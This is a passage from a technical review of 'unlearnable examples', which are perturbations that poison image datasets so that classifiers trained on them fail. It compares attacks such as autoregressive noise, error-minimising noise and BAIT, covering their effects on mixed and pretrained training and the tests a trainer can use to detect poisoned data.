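The network comes to rely on error-minimising noise and patches within the first epoch, before it can learn much from the photographs, which is the sequence gradient starvation describes. With autoregressive noise, the network learns almost the same things from poisoned images as from clean ones for about four epochs. Starvation can't be the full explanation in this case, because the network has time to learn natural features and must lose or override them later. Once the network can fit the labels using the noise, keeping the natural features does little to reduce the loss, and weight decay, a standard penalty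 that shrinks the weights, may erode them.

### Do predictions follow the perturbation?

If a network has learned to predict labels from the perturbations, it should do so even when the photograph shows a different class. Liu and colleagues tested this by adding randomly chosen perturbations from the training set to clean test images, usually of a different class. They then counted how often the network predicted the class the perturbation came from.

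With the linear-surrogate attack, 96.36% of predictions followed the perturbation, compared with 99.52% for autoregressive noise and 88.49% for neural tangent noise. Without the perturbations, the network trained on the linear-surrogate attack correctly classified only 22.42% of its own training images, and the network trained on autoregressive noise only 11.13%, so the networks had not simply memorised their training photographs.

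The robust error-minimising attack doesn't fit this account. Only 17.97% of predictions followed its perturbations, not far above the 10% expected by chance, even though training on it lowers clean test accuracy to 23.24%. A linear classifier can sort these perturbations perfectly when given them alone, but the network evidently didn't learn them as a signal that works on any photograph. Each perturbation's effect may depend on the image the poisoner computed it for. The swapped-perturbation test is therefore strong evidence that some attacks create a transferable shortcut, but such a shortcut doesn't explain all of them.

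### Patterns that networks learn quickly

The shortcut explanation implies that a pattern should work better if networks learn it sooner. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues tested this in the 2022 study that included the region patterns. For 25 kinds of poisoned CIFAR-10, they compared the first epoch in which training loss fell below 0.5 with the peak accuracy on clean test images. Networks that reached that loss sooner generally had lower peak accuracy.

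As with fine random patterns, a model can be useful earlier in training even if its final accuracy is low. With one version of targeted error-maximising noise, clean accuracy reached 57.30% at epoch 8 but ended at 8.15%. The two-feature case shows the same pattern on a smaller scale, with accuracy rising to 65% and then declining.

Failed attacks account for part of the correlation between fast training and low clean accuracy, however. If a network doesn't learn the perturbation, it has to fit the labels using the photographs, which takes longer and produces a model that works on clean images. Failed attacks therefore combine slow training with high clean accuracy, regardless of why successful attacks work. To separate this effect from any effect of easily learned perturbations, researchers would need to measure how quickly a network learns the perturbations alone, then test whether that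 speed predicts the drop in clean accuracy.

Other results from the same study support the broader idea that the pattern must be learnable. A perturbation can fool trained networks but work poorly as a training-data poison, or the reverse. Perturbations that combined changes of colour, shape and pixel values fooled four normally trained networks on an average of 91% of the images, yet a network trained on those images still reached 80.00% accuracy on clean data. Class-wise random noise fooled the same four networks only 12% of the time, but training on images with that noise left final accuracy near chance.

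### Does poisoning make networks more linear?

More specifically, Liu and colleagues propose that poisoning makes a deep network behave like a linear model, which has too little capacity to learn what objects look like. To measure linearity, they attacked trained models with the fast gradient sign method, which changes an image in a single step chosen to maximise the model's error. This attack works well if the network is nearly linear around the image, so they treated a larger drop in accuracy as a sign of greater linearity.

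One experiment compared networks trained on CIFAR-10 with half of the images poisoned to control networks trained on only the clean half. For the linear-surrogate attack, a step of 1/255 lowered accuracy by 44.4 percentage points, compared with 28.0 points for the control. At this step size, the drop exceeded the control's for all eight attacks tested, by 9.6 to 25.4 points.

Vulnerability to small pixel changes does increase, but it is a poor measure of linearity. In the two-feature case, two classifiers can both be exactly linear yet differ in how easily a small pixel change moves the feature they rely on. Changing each pixel value by 1/255 can move a small colour image by at most 0.22 along any direction. That is almost a full standard deviation of *p*, and it lowers the accuracy of the classifier with weights of 56 to 1 on clean images from 51% to about 20%. The accuracy of a classifier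 that uses only the natural feature falls from 69% to no less than 61%.

Liu and colleagues' measurements of the network's Jacobian support the same conclusion. The Jacobian records how strongly each output responds to a small change in each pixel, and its singular values give the strength of that response along different directions. On clean test images, the average largest singular value rose from 69.03 for a clean network to 72.76 for a poisoned one, and the smallest rose from 0.334 to 0.799. Liu and colleagues interpret this as greater sensitivity, which would make a one-step attack more damaging even if the network were no closer to linear.

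The pattern across attacks also fits the hypothesis poorly. Autoregressive noise, which a linear model cannot classify, produced nearly the largest extra drop, at 25.15 points. The effect is weak or absent when a smaller share of the images is poisoned. When 10% of the images carried the linear-surrogate perturbation, the extra drop at 1/255 was 1.4 points. With synthetic patches on 20% of the images, accuracy fell by 28.1 points, less than the 31.2-point drop in the control.

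Even if the one-step attack is a valid measure of linearity, linearity leaves much of the failure unexplained. The half-poisoned networks still classified about 90% of clean images correctly, so whatever the attack measured in them did not prevent accurate classification. Liu and colleagues also note that a purely linear classifier reaches around 40% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Their fully poisoned ResNet-18 reached only 12.77%, so limited capacity alone cannot explain the result, and the network must also be using the wrong features.

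A more direct test would compare a network's outputs with the linear approximation given by its Jacobian as an image moves away from its starting point. If the hypothesis is right, the approximation should stay accurate over a greater distance in poisoned networks.

### Noise that a linear model cannot classify

Autoregressive noise is the clearest case of an effective attack without linear separability. Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning*, generate it with no surrogate model and no access to the photographs:

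1. For each class and colour channel, draw eight random coefficients and scale them so that they sum to one. Discard any set that resembles an earlier one too closely.
2. For each image, fill the first two rows and columns of a grid with fresh random numbers.
3. Slide a 3 × 3 window across the grid. At each position, compute the last value as a weighted sum of the other eight, using the coefficients for that class and channel.
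4. Remove the random rows and columns, then scale the result to a Euclidean length of 1.

The same rule generates all the noise in a class, but the starting numbers differ, so two images in the same class can have quite different noise. Both noise patterns still have the same relationship between neighbouring pixels.

A smaller example shows why a linear model fails here. Suppose the noise has only two pixels. In class A the second value repeats the first, and in class B it is the first with its sign reversed. With starting values of 1 and −1, class A contains the points (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and class B contains (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Each class occupies two opposite corners of a square, so no straight line can separate them. But a small filter that subtracts one pixel from the other gives 0 for class A and either 2 or −2 for class B, and taking the absolute value then separates the classes.

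Convolutional networks slide small filters over an image and apply a nonlinear function to the results. Every autoregressive rule has a filter that outputs exactly zero wherever the noise follows that rule. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues used such filters to set the weights of a three-layer convolutional network by hand, and it classified the noise perfectly. Scaling the noise down leaves the zeros unchanged, which may help explain why the attack still works with smaller noise. Reducing the noise's Euclidean length from 1 to 0.5 raised clean test accuracy on CIFAR-10 only from 11.75% to 14.28%.

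Ten sets of rules worked for three datasets, lowering clean test accuracy to 6.77% on SVHN, 11.75% on CIFAR-10 and 11.65% on STL-10, another ten-class set of photographs. The noise also lowered accuracy to 19.66% for a vision transformer, which is not built from stacked convolutions. The next best attack in that comparison lowered the transformer's accuracy to 25.49%.

Linear models fit only 39.58% of the perturbations, and even that may overstate the linear signal, because a model with 30,720 weights can fit some chance patterns in 50,000 examples. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues (2023) also fitted linear models to the images themselves, and the fit was almost the same for poisoned images (53.97%) as for clean ones (53.94%).

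### What retraining the last layer recovers

The same 2023 paper tested whether poisoned networks learn anything useful about the photographs. A network such as ResNet-18 turns an image into a list of features, and a final linear layer turns those features into class scores. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues kept the features fixed and replaced the final layer with a new one trained on 5,000 clean images. The new layer can give more weight to natural features that were present but outweighed, as in the two-feature case, but it has few useful features to draw on if the network never learned them.

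They saved the network after every epoch and report the best result from any epoch. As a baseline, a new final layer on a network with random weights reached 35.97%.

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Linear fit rate of poisoned images | Clean test accuracy | Best accuracy with a new last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-maximising, targeted | 62.40% | 7.96% | 69.99% |
| Random, class-wise | 100% | 10.03% | 66.79% |
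| Autoregressive | 53.97% | 13.77% | 58.73% |
| Neural tangent | 31.48% | 40.78% | 57.12% |
| Synthetic patches | 100% | 25.75% | 43.31% |
| Robust error-minimising | 77.21% | 26.86% | 41.02% |
| Error-minimising, sample-wise | 100% | 24.56% | 39.56% |
| Error-minimising, class-wise | 100% | 14.49% | 34.09% |

Error-maximising noise led to the lowest clean test accuracy, yet networks trained with it learned the most useful features. The noise contains real features of other classes, so a network has to learn something about objects to use it, and the network's features kept improving throughout training. For this attack, the failure lies largely in how the last layer uses the features. With class-wise error-minimising noise, by contrast, even the best version of the network had slightly less useful features than a network with random weights.

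With random and autoregressive noise, the networks learned useful features in the first few epochs, but these features then deteriorated. This agrees with the gradient measurements for autoregressive noise, in which the network learned from the photographs before switching to the perturbations. The figures of 66.79% and 58.73% therefore come from networks early in training rather than the final ones.

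The results also depend on the network. A vision transformer beat its untrained baseline by at least seven percentage points on every attack, but GoogLeNet, a convolutional network, fell below its baseline on five of the eleven poisoned datasets tested, including the autoregressive one.

These accuracies show what the features contain, but retraining isn't a useful way to recover the data. In the autoregressive paper, a ResNet-18 trained from scratch on a clean tenth of CIFAR-10, also 5,000 images, reached 81.01%. Someone with that many clean images would do better to train a new network than to retrain the poisoned one. The accuracies matter more to data owners who want to keep models from learning anything about their pictures, because they show that low test accuracy doesn't guarantee that.

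The linear fit rate of 31.48% for neural tangent images conflicts with the 99.79% that Hapuarachchi and Xiong measured. In both papers, the autoregressive images are close to clean ones.

### Is separability necessary or sufficient?

Poisoning attacks can work without linear separability. Autoregressive noise is effective even though neither its perturbations nor the poisoned images are linearly separable. The images poisoned by the error-maximising and robust error-minimising attacks are not linearly separable either, as a linear model fits only 62% and 77% of them, respectively, yet the attacks still work. Linearly separable perturbations are common among optimised attacks, and Sandoval-Segura and colleagues suggest that this is simply because they are easy for an optimiser to find.

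Separability is not sufficient either, as the failures of noise without patches and of signals along slowly learned directions have already shown. In a simpler counterexample, the autoregressive paper gave each class one fixed random pattern with a Euclidean length of 1, which makes the perturbations trivially separable. The poisoned images should be separable too, given the earlier estimate of how little photographs vary along most directions. Yet a ResNet-18 trained on poisoned CIFAR-100 images reached 73.90% accuracy on clean ones, compared with 75.30% after clean training. In the 2023 paper, random class patterns at the usual 8/255 budget, with a length of 1.74, lowered accuracy on the same dataset to 1.30%.

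The choice of network can affect accuracy on clean images as much as the size of the pattern does. On CIFAR-10, random class patterns of length 1 lowered ResNet-18's accuracy to 18.45%, while VGG-19 still reached 81.98% and EfficientNet 86.89%, even though the perturbations were equally separable in each case.

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues suggest that simplicity may be a better criterion than linear separability. After any augmentation, the pattern must be easier for the trainer's network to learn than the features in the photographs. Both a flat boundary and an autoregressive rule that a few small filters can detect can meet this criterion. But simplicity explains an attack's success only if researchers can measure it before they see the attack's effect. The linear fit rate is one such measure, but it overrates some attacks and underrates others.

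## Does the attack work if only some images are altered or the model is pretrained?

A poisoner may want to lower the trained model's accuracy or to make the altered images useless to the trainer. If every image is perturbed, low accuracy on clean test images means the poisoner has achieved both goals. In a mixed dataset, the altered images can be useless while the model's accuracy stays high, because the trainer can still learn from the clean images.

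Liu and colleagues set a standard for the second goal. If 70% of the images are perturbed, a model trained on the whole set should do as well as one trained on the clean 30% alone. The performance gap between the two models measures how much the altered images contribute.

### Mixed data

Yu and colleagues ran this comparison with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, altering randomly chosen images from all ten classes. The table gives clean test accuracy.

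| Share altered | Clean remainder alone | With error-minimising images | With error-maximising images | With synthetic patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 93.9% | 94.1% | 93.7% | 94.0% |
| 50% | 92.4% | 92.8% | 92.2% | 92.9% |
| 80% | 86.5% | 86.8% | 88.2% | 86.3% |
| 90% | 82.6% | 85.2% | 85.3% | 85.7% |

The attacks do little damage to the model when some images are left unaltered. With patches on 90% of the images, accuracy is 85.7%, compared with 13.5% when every image has them. But the patched images also contribute little to training, since adding 45,000 of them to the clean 10% raises accuracy by only 3.1 percentage points.

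How much the altered images improve accuracy depends on how the trainer processes the images. Cai, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, repeated the comparison after filtering fine detail out of the training images. Training on the clean tenth alone then gave 75.49% accuracy, and adding the images with synthetic patches raised it almost ten points, to 85.32%. Adding images altered by their own attack, which spreads the perturbation across coarse and fine detail, raised accuracy by 2.3 points.

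Liu and colleagues found that accuracy falls sharply only when the linear-surrogate attack alters more than about 80% of the images. Accuracy is 82.26% with 80% altered, 76.97% with 90% and 12.87% with all of them. It drops at about the same point when the model is trained on only the remaining clean images, so the fall mostly reflects a shortage of clean images. They estimate that 45,000 altered images improve the model less than 5,000 additional clean ones would.

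The two-feature classifier from the previous section partly explains this. In a mixed dataset, the planted feature is strong in some images of a class and absent in others, so it predicts the label less reliably and the classifier gives it less weight. When no images are clean, the least-squares linear classifier weights the planted feature 56 times as heavily as the natural one. The ratio falls to about 9 when a tenth of the images are clean and about 2 when half are. Accuracy on clean images rises from 51% to 58% and then 67% across these three cases, close to the 69% that the natural feature allows. Deep networks recover more completely, presumably because they can use the planted pattern in images that have it and the natural content in images that don't.

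### The strongest attacks on a full dataset can be the weakest on a mixed one

Liu and colleagues also measured seven other attacks on mixed data. Ranked by accuracy, these attacks fall in almost the opposite order on 90% altered data as on fully altered data.

| Attack | All images altered | 90% altered |
|---|---|---|
| Self-ensemble protection | 8.94% | 82.47% |
| Linear surrogate | 12.87% | 76.97% |
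| Autoregressive | 17.57% | 79.55% |
| Error-maximising, targeted | 19.11% | 80.40% |
| Robust error-minimising | 23.24% | 74.86% |
| Synthetic patches | 23.92% | 74.30% |
| Error-minimising | 24.82% | 70.37% |
| Neural tangent | 30.22% | 71.49% |

Training on only the clean tenth of the data gave accuracies from 68.78% to 71.12% in five separate runs, so adding error-minimising images improves accuracy very little, while adding targeted error-maximising images improves it by about nine points. This fits the earlier evidence from retraining the last layer, where error-maximising noise left the most useful features in the network. A data owner who chooses an attack by how accurate models are after training on fully altered data could end up with one whose images are more useful to the trainer.

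The baselines depend heavily on the training recipe. Yu and colleagues got 82.6% when they trained the same type of network on a clean tenth of the same dataset, so gaps of a few points between studies are not very informative.

### The gradient-orthogonality theorem

Liu and colleagues offer a theorem to explain why altered images don't stop a network from learning from clean ones. Let α be the share of altered images, *L*_c the average loss on the clean images and *L*_u the average loss on the altered ones. Training minimises α*L*_u + (1 − α)*L*_c. After one small gradient step with learning rate η, the clean loss changes by approximately

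$$\Delta L_c \approx -\eta\,\nabla L_c\cdot\big[\alpha\,\nabla L_u + (1-\alpha)\,\nabla L_c\big]$$

If the two gradients are orthogonal, their dot product is zero and the first term disappears:

$$\Delta L_c \approx -\eta\,(1-\alpha)\,\|\nabla L_c\|^2$$

The clean loss then falls as if the network were training on the clean images alone with a learning rate of (1 − α)η. With 90% of the images altered, each step makes a tenth as much progress as a step on clean images alone. But a pass through the whole dataset has ten times as many steps as a pass through the clean images, so progress per pass is about the same.

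The theorem is simple algebra, so its value depends on the assumption that the gradients are orthogonal throughout training. The only evidence for this assumption is the gradient comparison in the previous section, which used networks trained on altered data alone. Before training, the cosine similarity was between 0.62 and 0.73, far from orthogonal. By epoch 10 it was between −0.09 and 0.01 for all eight attacks, but training lasts 100 epochs. The theorem concerns a network that trains on clean and altered images together, and Liu and colleagues did not measure the gradients in that setting.

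Small departures from orthogonality matter when most images are altered. If α is 0.9 and the two gradients are equally long, a cosine of −0.11 cancels all progress on the clean loss. Some of the measured values are close to this. But the altered images' gradients probably shrink once the network has learned the patterns, which limits the harm. The positive similarity early in training may explain why altered images help slightly, since they wouldn't help at all if the gradients were exactly orthogonal.

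### An attack that raises the Bayes error

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) report a much larger effect on mixed data in *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimization*. Training on only the clean half of CIFAR-10 gave 91.16% accuracy, but adding the other half, altered by their method, lowered accuracy to 69.68%.

Their method blurs the boundaries between classes instead of adding a signal that separates them. The Bayes error is the lowest error rate that any classifier could achieve on a distribution:

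$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[1-\max_c\,p(y=c\mid x)\Big]$$

It is zero if every image belongs unambiguously to one class, and it grows as the classes overlap. To estimate the probability that image *i* belongs to class *c*, the method takes a vote among the other images, weighted by their similarity *s* to image *i*:

$$\hat p(c\mid x_i)=\frac{\sum_{j\ne i}[y_j=c]\;s(x_j,x_i)}{\sum_{j\ne i}s(x_j,x_i)}$$

The method uses a ResNet-18 to convert the images into features and measures the similarity between them. Gradient steps then alter the images, within a limit of 8/255, to make the votes less decisive. On CIFAR-10, the estimated Bayes error rose from 0.0565 to 0.2453.

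The experiments are similar enough to compare. All three studies trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with half of the images altered.

| Study | Clean half alone | With error-minimising images | With the study's own method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | 92.4% | 92.8% | 92.9% |
| Liu and colleagues | about 88% | 89.45% | 89.73% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 91.16% | 92.51% | 69.68% |

The measurements are consistent. All three studies found that error-minimising images leave accuracy about where it was or slightly higher, and only the Bayes-error images cause a large drop. The new result does contradict the broader claim by Liu and colleagues that unlearnable examples cannot substantially reduce accuracy when they make up only part of a dataset. Their theorem still holds because it applies only when the gradients are orthogonal, a condition the Bayes-error images probably violate. An image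 whose features have moved towards another class but whose label has not changed acts somewhat like a mislabelled image, and its gradient may oppose those of clean images, though neither study measured this.

The word "provably" in the title refers only to a guarantee about the estimated Bayes error. Zhang and colleagues prove that their procedure, with a small enough step size, never lowers this estimate, even if some images must stay unchanged. The estimate depends on the chosen network's features and applies to the altered images, whereas the test uses clean ones. A Bayes error of 0.2453 would still allow about 75% accuracy on the altered distribution, yet a network trained entirely on altered images scored 28.12% on clean ones, so the theory doesn't account for most of the drop.

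The method is also weaker than many shortcut attacks when every image is altered. It serves the first goal better in a mixed dataset, but a trainer who identifies and discards the altered half gets back to 91.16% accuracy.

### Altering whole classes

A poisoner who controls all the images of a class can do more damage with the same number of images. Yu and colleagues altered one, three or five randomly chosen CIFAR-10 classes. With synthetic patches, accuracy on the altered classes was 2.7%, 0.6% and 2.9%, respectively, while accuracy on the clean classes stayed between 93.2% and 94.7%. Error-minimising noise gave similar results.

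These accuracies are below the 10% expected from guessing. The network learned to recognise each altered class by its pattern. A clean picture of a bird lacks that pattern, which is the only feature the network uses to identify birds, so the picture resembles the clean classes more. When Cai and colleagues altered only the bird class, the network classified clean test birds as various other classes, but it rarely classified other animals or vehicles as birds.

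Altering every image in one class, a tenth of the training set, lowers average accuracy over all ten classes to about 85.5%. Altering 20% of the images at random leaves average accuracy at 94.0%. Altering one class does more damage because no clean examples of that class remain in the training data.

Face recognition is a natural application because each person is a class. Yu and colleagues used WebFace, a dataset with 10,575 identities, and added synthetic patches to all the training images of 50 people. An Inception-ResNet network then recognised those people in 13.6% of their clean test photographs, compared with more than 80% for everyone else. Huang and colleagues had earlier reported about 16% with error-minimising noise, computed using 100 identities from a second dataset.

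With so many identities, random guessing would be right about 0.01% of the time, so the network still learned something about the 50 faces. The test also assumes that the trainer has no unaltered photographs of those people. If the trainer had pictures posted by friends, or posted before the person began altering images, the training data would again mix altered and unaltered images.

### Starting from a pretrained model

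Many people fine-tune a network, meaning they take one already trained on a large dataset such as ImageNet and continue training it on their own images. In most research on these attacks, the network instead starts from random weights. The CIFAR-10 accuracies in earlier sections for error-minimising noise, synthetic patches and the linear surrogate were measured this way, as were the mixed-data results above.

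In *When Priors Backfire*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-18 on altered CIFAR-10 images. The table includes two later optimised attacks, transferable unlearnable examples and game unlearnable examples, and the study's own remedy, BAIT. In the last column, a tenth of the images are clean.

| Attack | Random start, all altered | Pretrained, all altered | Pretrained, 90% altered |
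|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 84.10% | 67.57% (clean tenth alone) |
| Error-minimising | 16.42% | 61.82% | 77.28% |
| Robust error-minimising | 15.18% | 74.46% | 79.81% |
| Synthetic patches | 13.54% | 54.20% | 74.91% |
| Transferable | 10.67% | 82.72% | 82.97% |
| Game | 13.25% | 23.17% | 74.50% |
| BAIT | 10.18% | 14.40% | 71.88% |

Fine-tuning on clean images reaches only 84.10% accuracy in this set-up, so the transferable attack, which lowers it to 82.72%, has almost no effect. The planted patterns are still in the images and just as separable, but the pretrained network can classify the images without them.

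Li and colleagues argue that a pretrained network already has features that connect an image's content to its label, and can use those instead of the shortcut. As they replaced more of its pretrained layers with random ones, accuracy on clean images fell steadily. During training on error-minimising images, the weights of a randomly initialised network soon almost stopped changing, while those of the pretrained network changed about as much as they did on clean data. This fits the gradient starvation account, because a pretrained network has already learned natural features before it sees the planted pattern.

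A pretrained model's early layers seem to matter most for resisting the attack. Wang and colleagues froze parts of a pretrained ResNet-18 during fine-tuning. With autoregressive noise, freezing the first two of its four blocks gave 79.27% accuracy, while freezing the last two gave 12.41%. In the frozen early blocks, the features of clean and altered images had a cosine similarity above 0.98. Wang and colleagues attribute this to filters that are tuned to the coarse structure of natural images and pass on little of the finer perturbations.

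### Perturbations designed for pretrained models

Using a pretrained surrogate isn't enough to make the attack work on a pretrained model. When Li and colleagues recomputed error-minimising noise this way, accuracy fell only from 61.82% to 59.84%. Wang and colleagues also froze the surrogate's early layers, which lowered accuracy to 28% when the trainer started from exactly the same weights as the surrogate. With other pretrained weights, accuracy was at least 45%.

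BAIT changes the objective. Let *x*ⁱ be an image of class *i*, and δʲ the pattern for a different class *j*:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}\,\ell\big(f_\theta(x^i+\delta^j),\,y^j\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\theta\in\arg\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\,\ell\big(f_\theta(x^i+\delta^i),\,y^i\big)$$

The surrogate first trains normally on images with their own class's pattern. The poisoner then puts the "ship" pattern on a cat image and adjusts the pattern until the surrogate classifies the image as a ship. This turns the swapped-perturbation test from the previous section into a training goal, so the pattern has to override what the photograph shows. The method starts with the wrong class that the surrogate ranks as most likely, then uses random classes, and finally the least likely class. The first stage alone gives an accuracy of 23.68%, compared with 14.40% for all three.

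The patterns also work on networks pretrained on other datasets, which reach 20.58% accuracy after pretraining on CIFAR-100 and 9.75% after SVHN. They are less effective when there are many classes. On CIFAR-100, four pretrained networks reached between 20.77% and 28.02% accuracy, compared with 1% for guessing. Like other class-wise attacks, BAIT is vulnerable if an original image leaks.

Wang and colleagues propose a different remedy. They keep the surrogate's early-layer statistics on altered images close to a reference network's statistics on clean images, so that frozen early layers are less likely to filter out the perturbation. With frozen early layers, accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 32.96% under their attack, compared with 46.88% under the best earlier attack they tested. Neither study compares the two remedies or tests the linear-surrogate attack on pretrained networks.

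Pretraining also makes altered images more useful in a mixed dataset. When a tenth of the images are clean, adding error-minimising images raises accuracy by 9.7 points, adding transferable ones raises it by 15.4, and even BAIT images raise it by 4.3. With the transferable images, accuracy reaches 82.97%, nearly the 83.13% that Li and colleagues obtained by fine-tuning on nine-tenths of the unaltered dataset.

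## How can a trainer tell that a dataset has been poisoned this way?

The quickest check is to train a model on the dataset and test it on a few images known to be clean. A trainer who has no such images can fit a very simple model to the dataset and see how well it predicts the labels. Such models classify most collections of photographs badly, so almost perfect accuracy is a warning sign. Both checks can miss poisoned datasets, and the second can also flag clean ones.

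### Why ordinary validation misses the attack

If the poisoner has altered every image, the images held back for validation also carry the patterns, so a model that has learned only the patterns still scores well on validation. Zhu and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 poisoned in five ways, including with error-minimising, neural tangent and autoregressive noise. Accuracy was at least 99.98% on held-back poisoned images and at most 15.27% on clean ones.

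A score above 95% on CIFAR-10 should raise suspicion, because good networks normally reach only about that level. Unusually fast training is another hint. When Zhu and colleagues lowered the learning rate to 0.0001, a thousandth of their usual value, networks trained on clean photographs did not converge, but those trained on poisoned images still reached 100% training accuracy.

A trainer can test for this poisoning with a very small set of trusted clean images. Suppose a sound model would classify 90% of clean images correctly and a poisoned one 25%. With 20 trusted images, the poisoned model has less than a 0.1% chance of getting 12 or more right, and the sound model has less than a 0.01% chance of getting fewer than 12 right.

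The check is weaker when the poisoner has altered only some of the images, because the model can learn from the rest and score almost normally. If the poisoner has altered whole classes, the trainer needs trusted images from every class to measure each class's accuracy separately, because overall accuracy may fall only a little.

Some attacks also aim to preserve clean accuracy. *Deferred Poisoning*, by He, Tian and colleagues, describes perturbations that sharply increase the curvature of a trained model's loss around each image, so that a slight change to the image causes an error. Poisoning lowered DenseNet-121's clean accuracy on TinyImageNet only from 74% to 73%, but it lowered VGG-16's on CIFAR-10 from 89% to 75%, which a trainer might well notice. With Gaussian noise added to the CIFAR-10 test images, the cleanly trained VGG-16 scored 80% and the poisoned one 45%. A trainer can therefore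 extend the check by adding mild noise to the trusted images and testing the model again.

### The simple-network test

Zhu and colleagues propose two tests that need no clean images. The first measures how well a simple network fits the labels:

1. Choose a linear classifier, or a two-layer network whose hidden layer has as many units as an image has pixel values (3,072 for CIFAR-10).
2. Train it on the whole dataset with the usual classification loss.
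3. Measure its accuracy on the same images.
4. Flag the dataset as poisoned if the accuracy exceeds 70%.

With a linear classifier, this test measures the linear fit rate, which random class patterns raise to 100% or close to it. The two-layer network can also detect patterns that no flat boundary separates. In the earlier two-pixel example of autoregressive noise, the classes differed in the absolute difference between the pixels. Two hidden units are enough to compute that value, one for positive differences and one for negative.

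Zhu and colleagues advise against a third layer because a three-layer network fits clean photographs too well. Even the two-layer network has more than nine million weights for CIFAR-10, which is probably enough to memorise the 50,000 labels if training ran long enough. The test therefore measures how easily a network fits the labels under a particular training schedule, and the 70% threshold makes sense only for similar schedules.

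### The brightness-shift test

The second test uses a deep network and makes the photographs themselves a poor guide to the label:

1. Split the dataset at random into a training part and a validation part.
2. Subtract 0.5 from every pixel value in the training part, or add 0.5. Leave the validation part unchanged.
3. Train a deep network, such as ResNet-18, on the shifted images without augmentation.
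4. Measure its accuracy on the unshifted validation images, and flag the dataset if it exceeds 70%.

A network trained to recognise objects in very dark pictures does poorly on pictures of normal brightness. On clean CIFAR-10, accuracy was 49.08% after the darkening shift and 42.12% after the brightening one. A uniform brightness shift hardly affects most planted patterns, so a network that relies on them stays accurate.

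The shift has to be large. With a shift of +0.2, the network trained on clean CIFAR-10 still scored 75.69%, so a trainer would have wrongly concluded that the dataset was poisoned.

### Results by attack and dataset

The table gives the accuracies Zhu and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10. An accuracy above 70% flags a dataset as poisoned. Adversarial inducing noise is an attack designed to withstand adversarial training. Contrastive poisoning targets contrastive learning, in which a network learns without labels by matching different versions of the same image.

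| Training images | Linear classifier | Two-layer network | Brightness −0.5 | Brightness +0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 46.53% | 57.33% | 49.08% | 42.12% |
| Random, class-wise | 100.0% | 99.13% | 100.0% | 99.84% |
| Error-minimising, sample-wise | 99.99% | 99.77% | 97.85% | 100.0% |
| One-pixel shortcut | 99.94% | 99.78% | 98.66% | 85.13% |
| Neural tangent | 97.39% | 99.13% | 90.82% | 95.26% |
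| Error-maximising | 82.48% | 97.52% | 99.96% | 99.20% |
| Robust error-minimising | 78.49% | 99.41% | 99.10% | 99.40% |
| Adversarial inducing | 53.37% | 98.94% | 86.25% | 75.48% |
| Autoregressive | 46.96% | 96.75% | 90.96% | 99.98% |
| Contrastive poisoning | 47.49% | 56.87% | 81.31% | 78.28% |
| CUDA (class-wise filters) | 97.89% | 80.40% | 13.62% | 25.08% |

The two-layer network also separated clean from poisoned data on the two larger datasets, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. For six attacks on CIFAR-100, its accuracy ranged from 83.34% to 89.94%, compared with 26.52% on clean images. On TinyImageNet, the range was 97.21% to 98.75%, compared with 7.24%. The darkening shift gave an accuracy of at least 94.36% for every attack on either dataset, compared with 42.15% on clean CIFAR-100 images and 30.63% on clean TinyImageNet images.

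Zhu and colleagues tested 30 poisoned versions of the three datasets. At the 70% threshold, the linear classifier misses six of them, the brightening shift misses two, and the two-layer network and the darkening shift each miss one. The two-layer network misses contrastive poisoning and the darkening shift misses CUDA, so a trainer who ran these two tests and flagged any dataset that either one detected would have caught all 30.

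CUDA probably passes the brightness test because a filter changes each image in proportion to the image's own content, rather than adding a separate pattern that could survive a large change in brightness.

### What augmentation does to the test

Random crops and flips move the pattern out of line with a linear classifier's fixed weights. Zhu and colleagues found that these augmentations can easily destroy linear separability, which was one reason they added the two-layer network. That network still fits most poisoned datasets under these ordinary augmentations.

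Stronger augmentation defeats the two-layer network too. Zhu and colleagues repeated the test with random resizing, flips, colour changes and occasional loss of colour.

| Training images | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 27.41% | 10.67% |
| 16 regions, class-wise | 35.20% | 16.57% |
| Robust error-minimising | 27.27% | 11.51% |

None of these figures is close to 70%, and the figure for the robust noise is almost the same as for clean data. A trainer can avoid this problem by running the test without augmentation, even if the final model will be trained with it.

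Augmentation probably also explains why the two-layer network fits only 7.24% of clean TinyImageNet while a linear classifier fits 49.38%, even though a two-layer network of this width can reproduce any linear classifier. The paper's standard settings for TinyImageNet include crops, flips, colour changes and blanked-out patches. If the paper applied these augmentations only to the two-layer network, a trainer who ran that network without them would fit much more of the clean data and would need a higher threshold.

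### False alarms

At the 70% threshold, neither test raised a false alarm on clean CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or TinyImageNet. But with only three datasets, the true false alarm rate could still be as high as 63% at the 95% confidence level. All three also contain small photographs of varied scenes, which are unusually hard for a linear classifier, so false alarms may be more common on clean data that a linear classifier can fit more easily.

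Handwritten digits are much easier to classify linearly. A linear classifier typically gets more than 90% of the images right across all ten digits, so the linear test would flag a clean set. Pairs of digits are easier still. If the scatter is Gaussian, a boundary midway across the gap between sixes and nines described earlier would classify 99.97% of the images correctly. The brightness test might also fail on digits, because the shape of a pen stroke stays recognisable when the whole picture becomes lighter.

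Having only two classes makes the threshold less reliable for photographs too, because guessing alone gives 50% instead of 10%.

Large images cause another false alarm. As explained earlier, a linear classifier can separate about 150,000 clean colour photographs of 224 by 224 pixels. The 100-class ImageNet subset that Sandoval-Segura and colleagues used has 129,395 training images, so a linear classifier could in principle fit all of them at full resolution without any poison.

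A different threshold would not solve these problems. Lowering it to 50% for the linear test would leave four of the 30 poisoned versions undetected, and lowering it to 40% would flag clean CIFAR-10 and clean TinyImageNet.

### Comparing with trusted data

A trainer with some trusted images of the same kind can replace the fixed threshold with a comparison. The cheapest version needs only a linear classifier:

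1. Train the classifier on part of the suspect dataset, without augmentation.
2. Measure its accuracy on suspect images that it has not seen.
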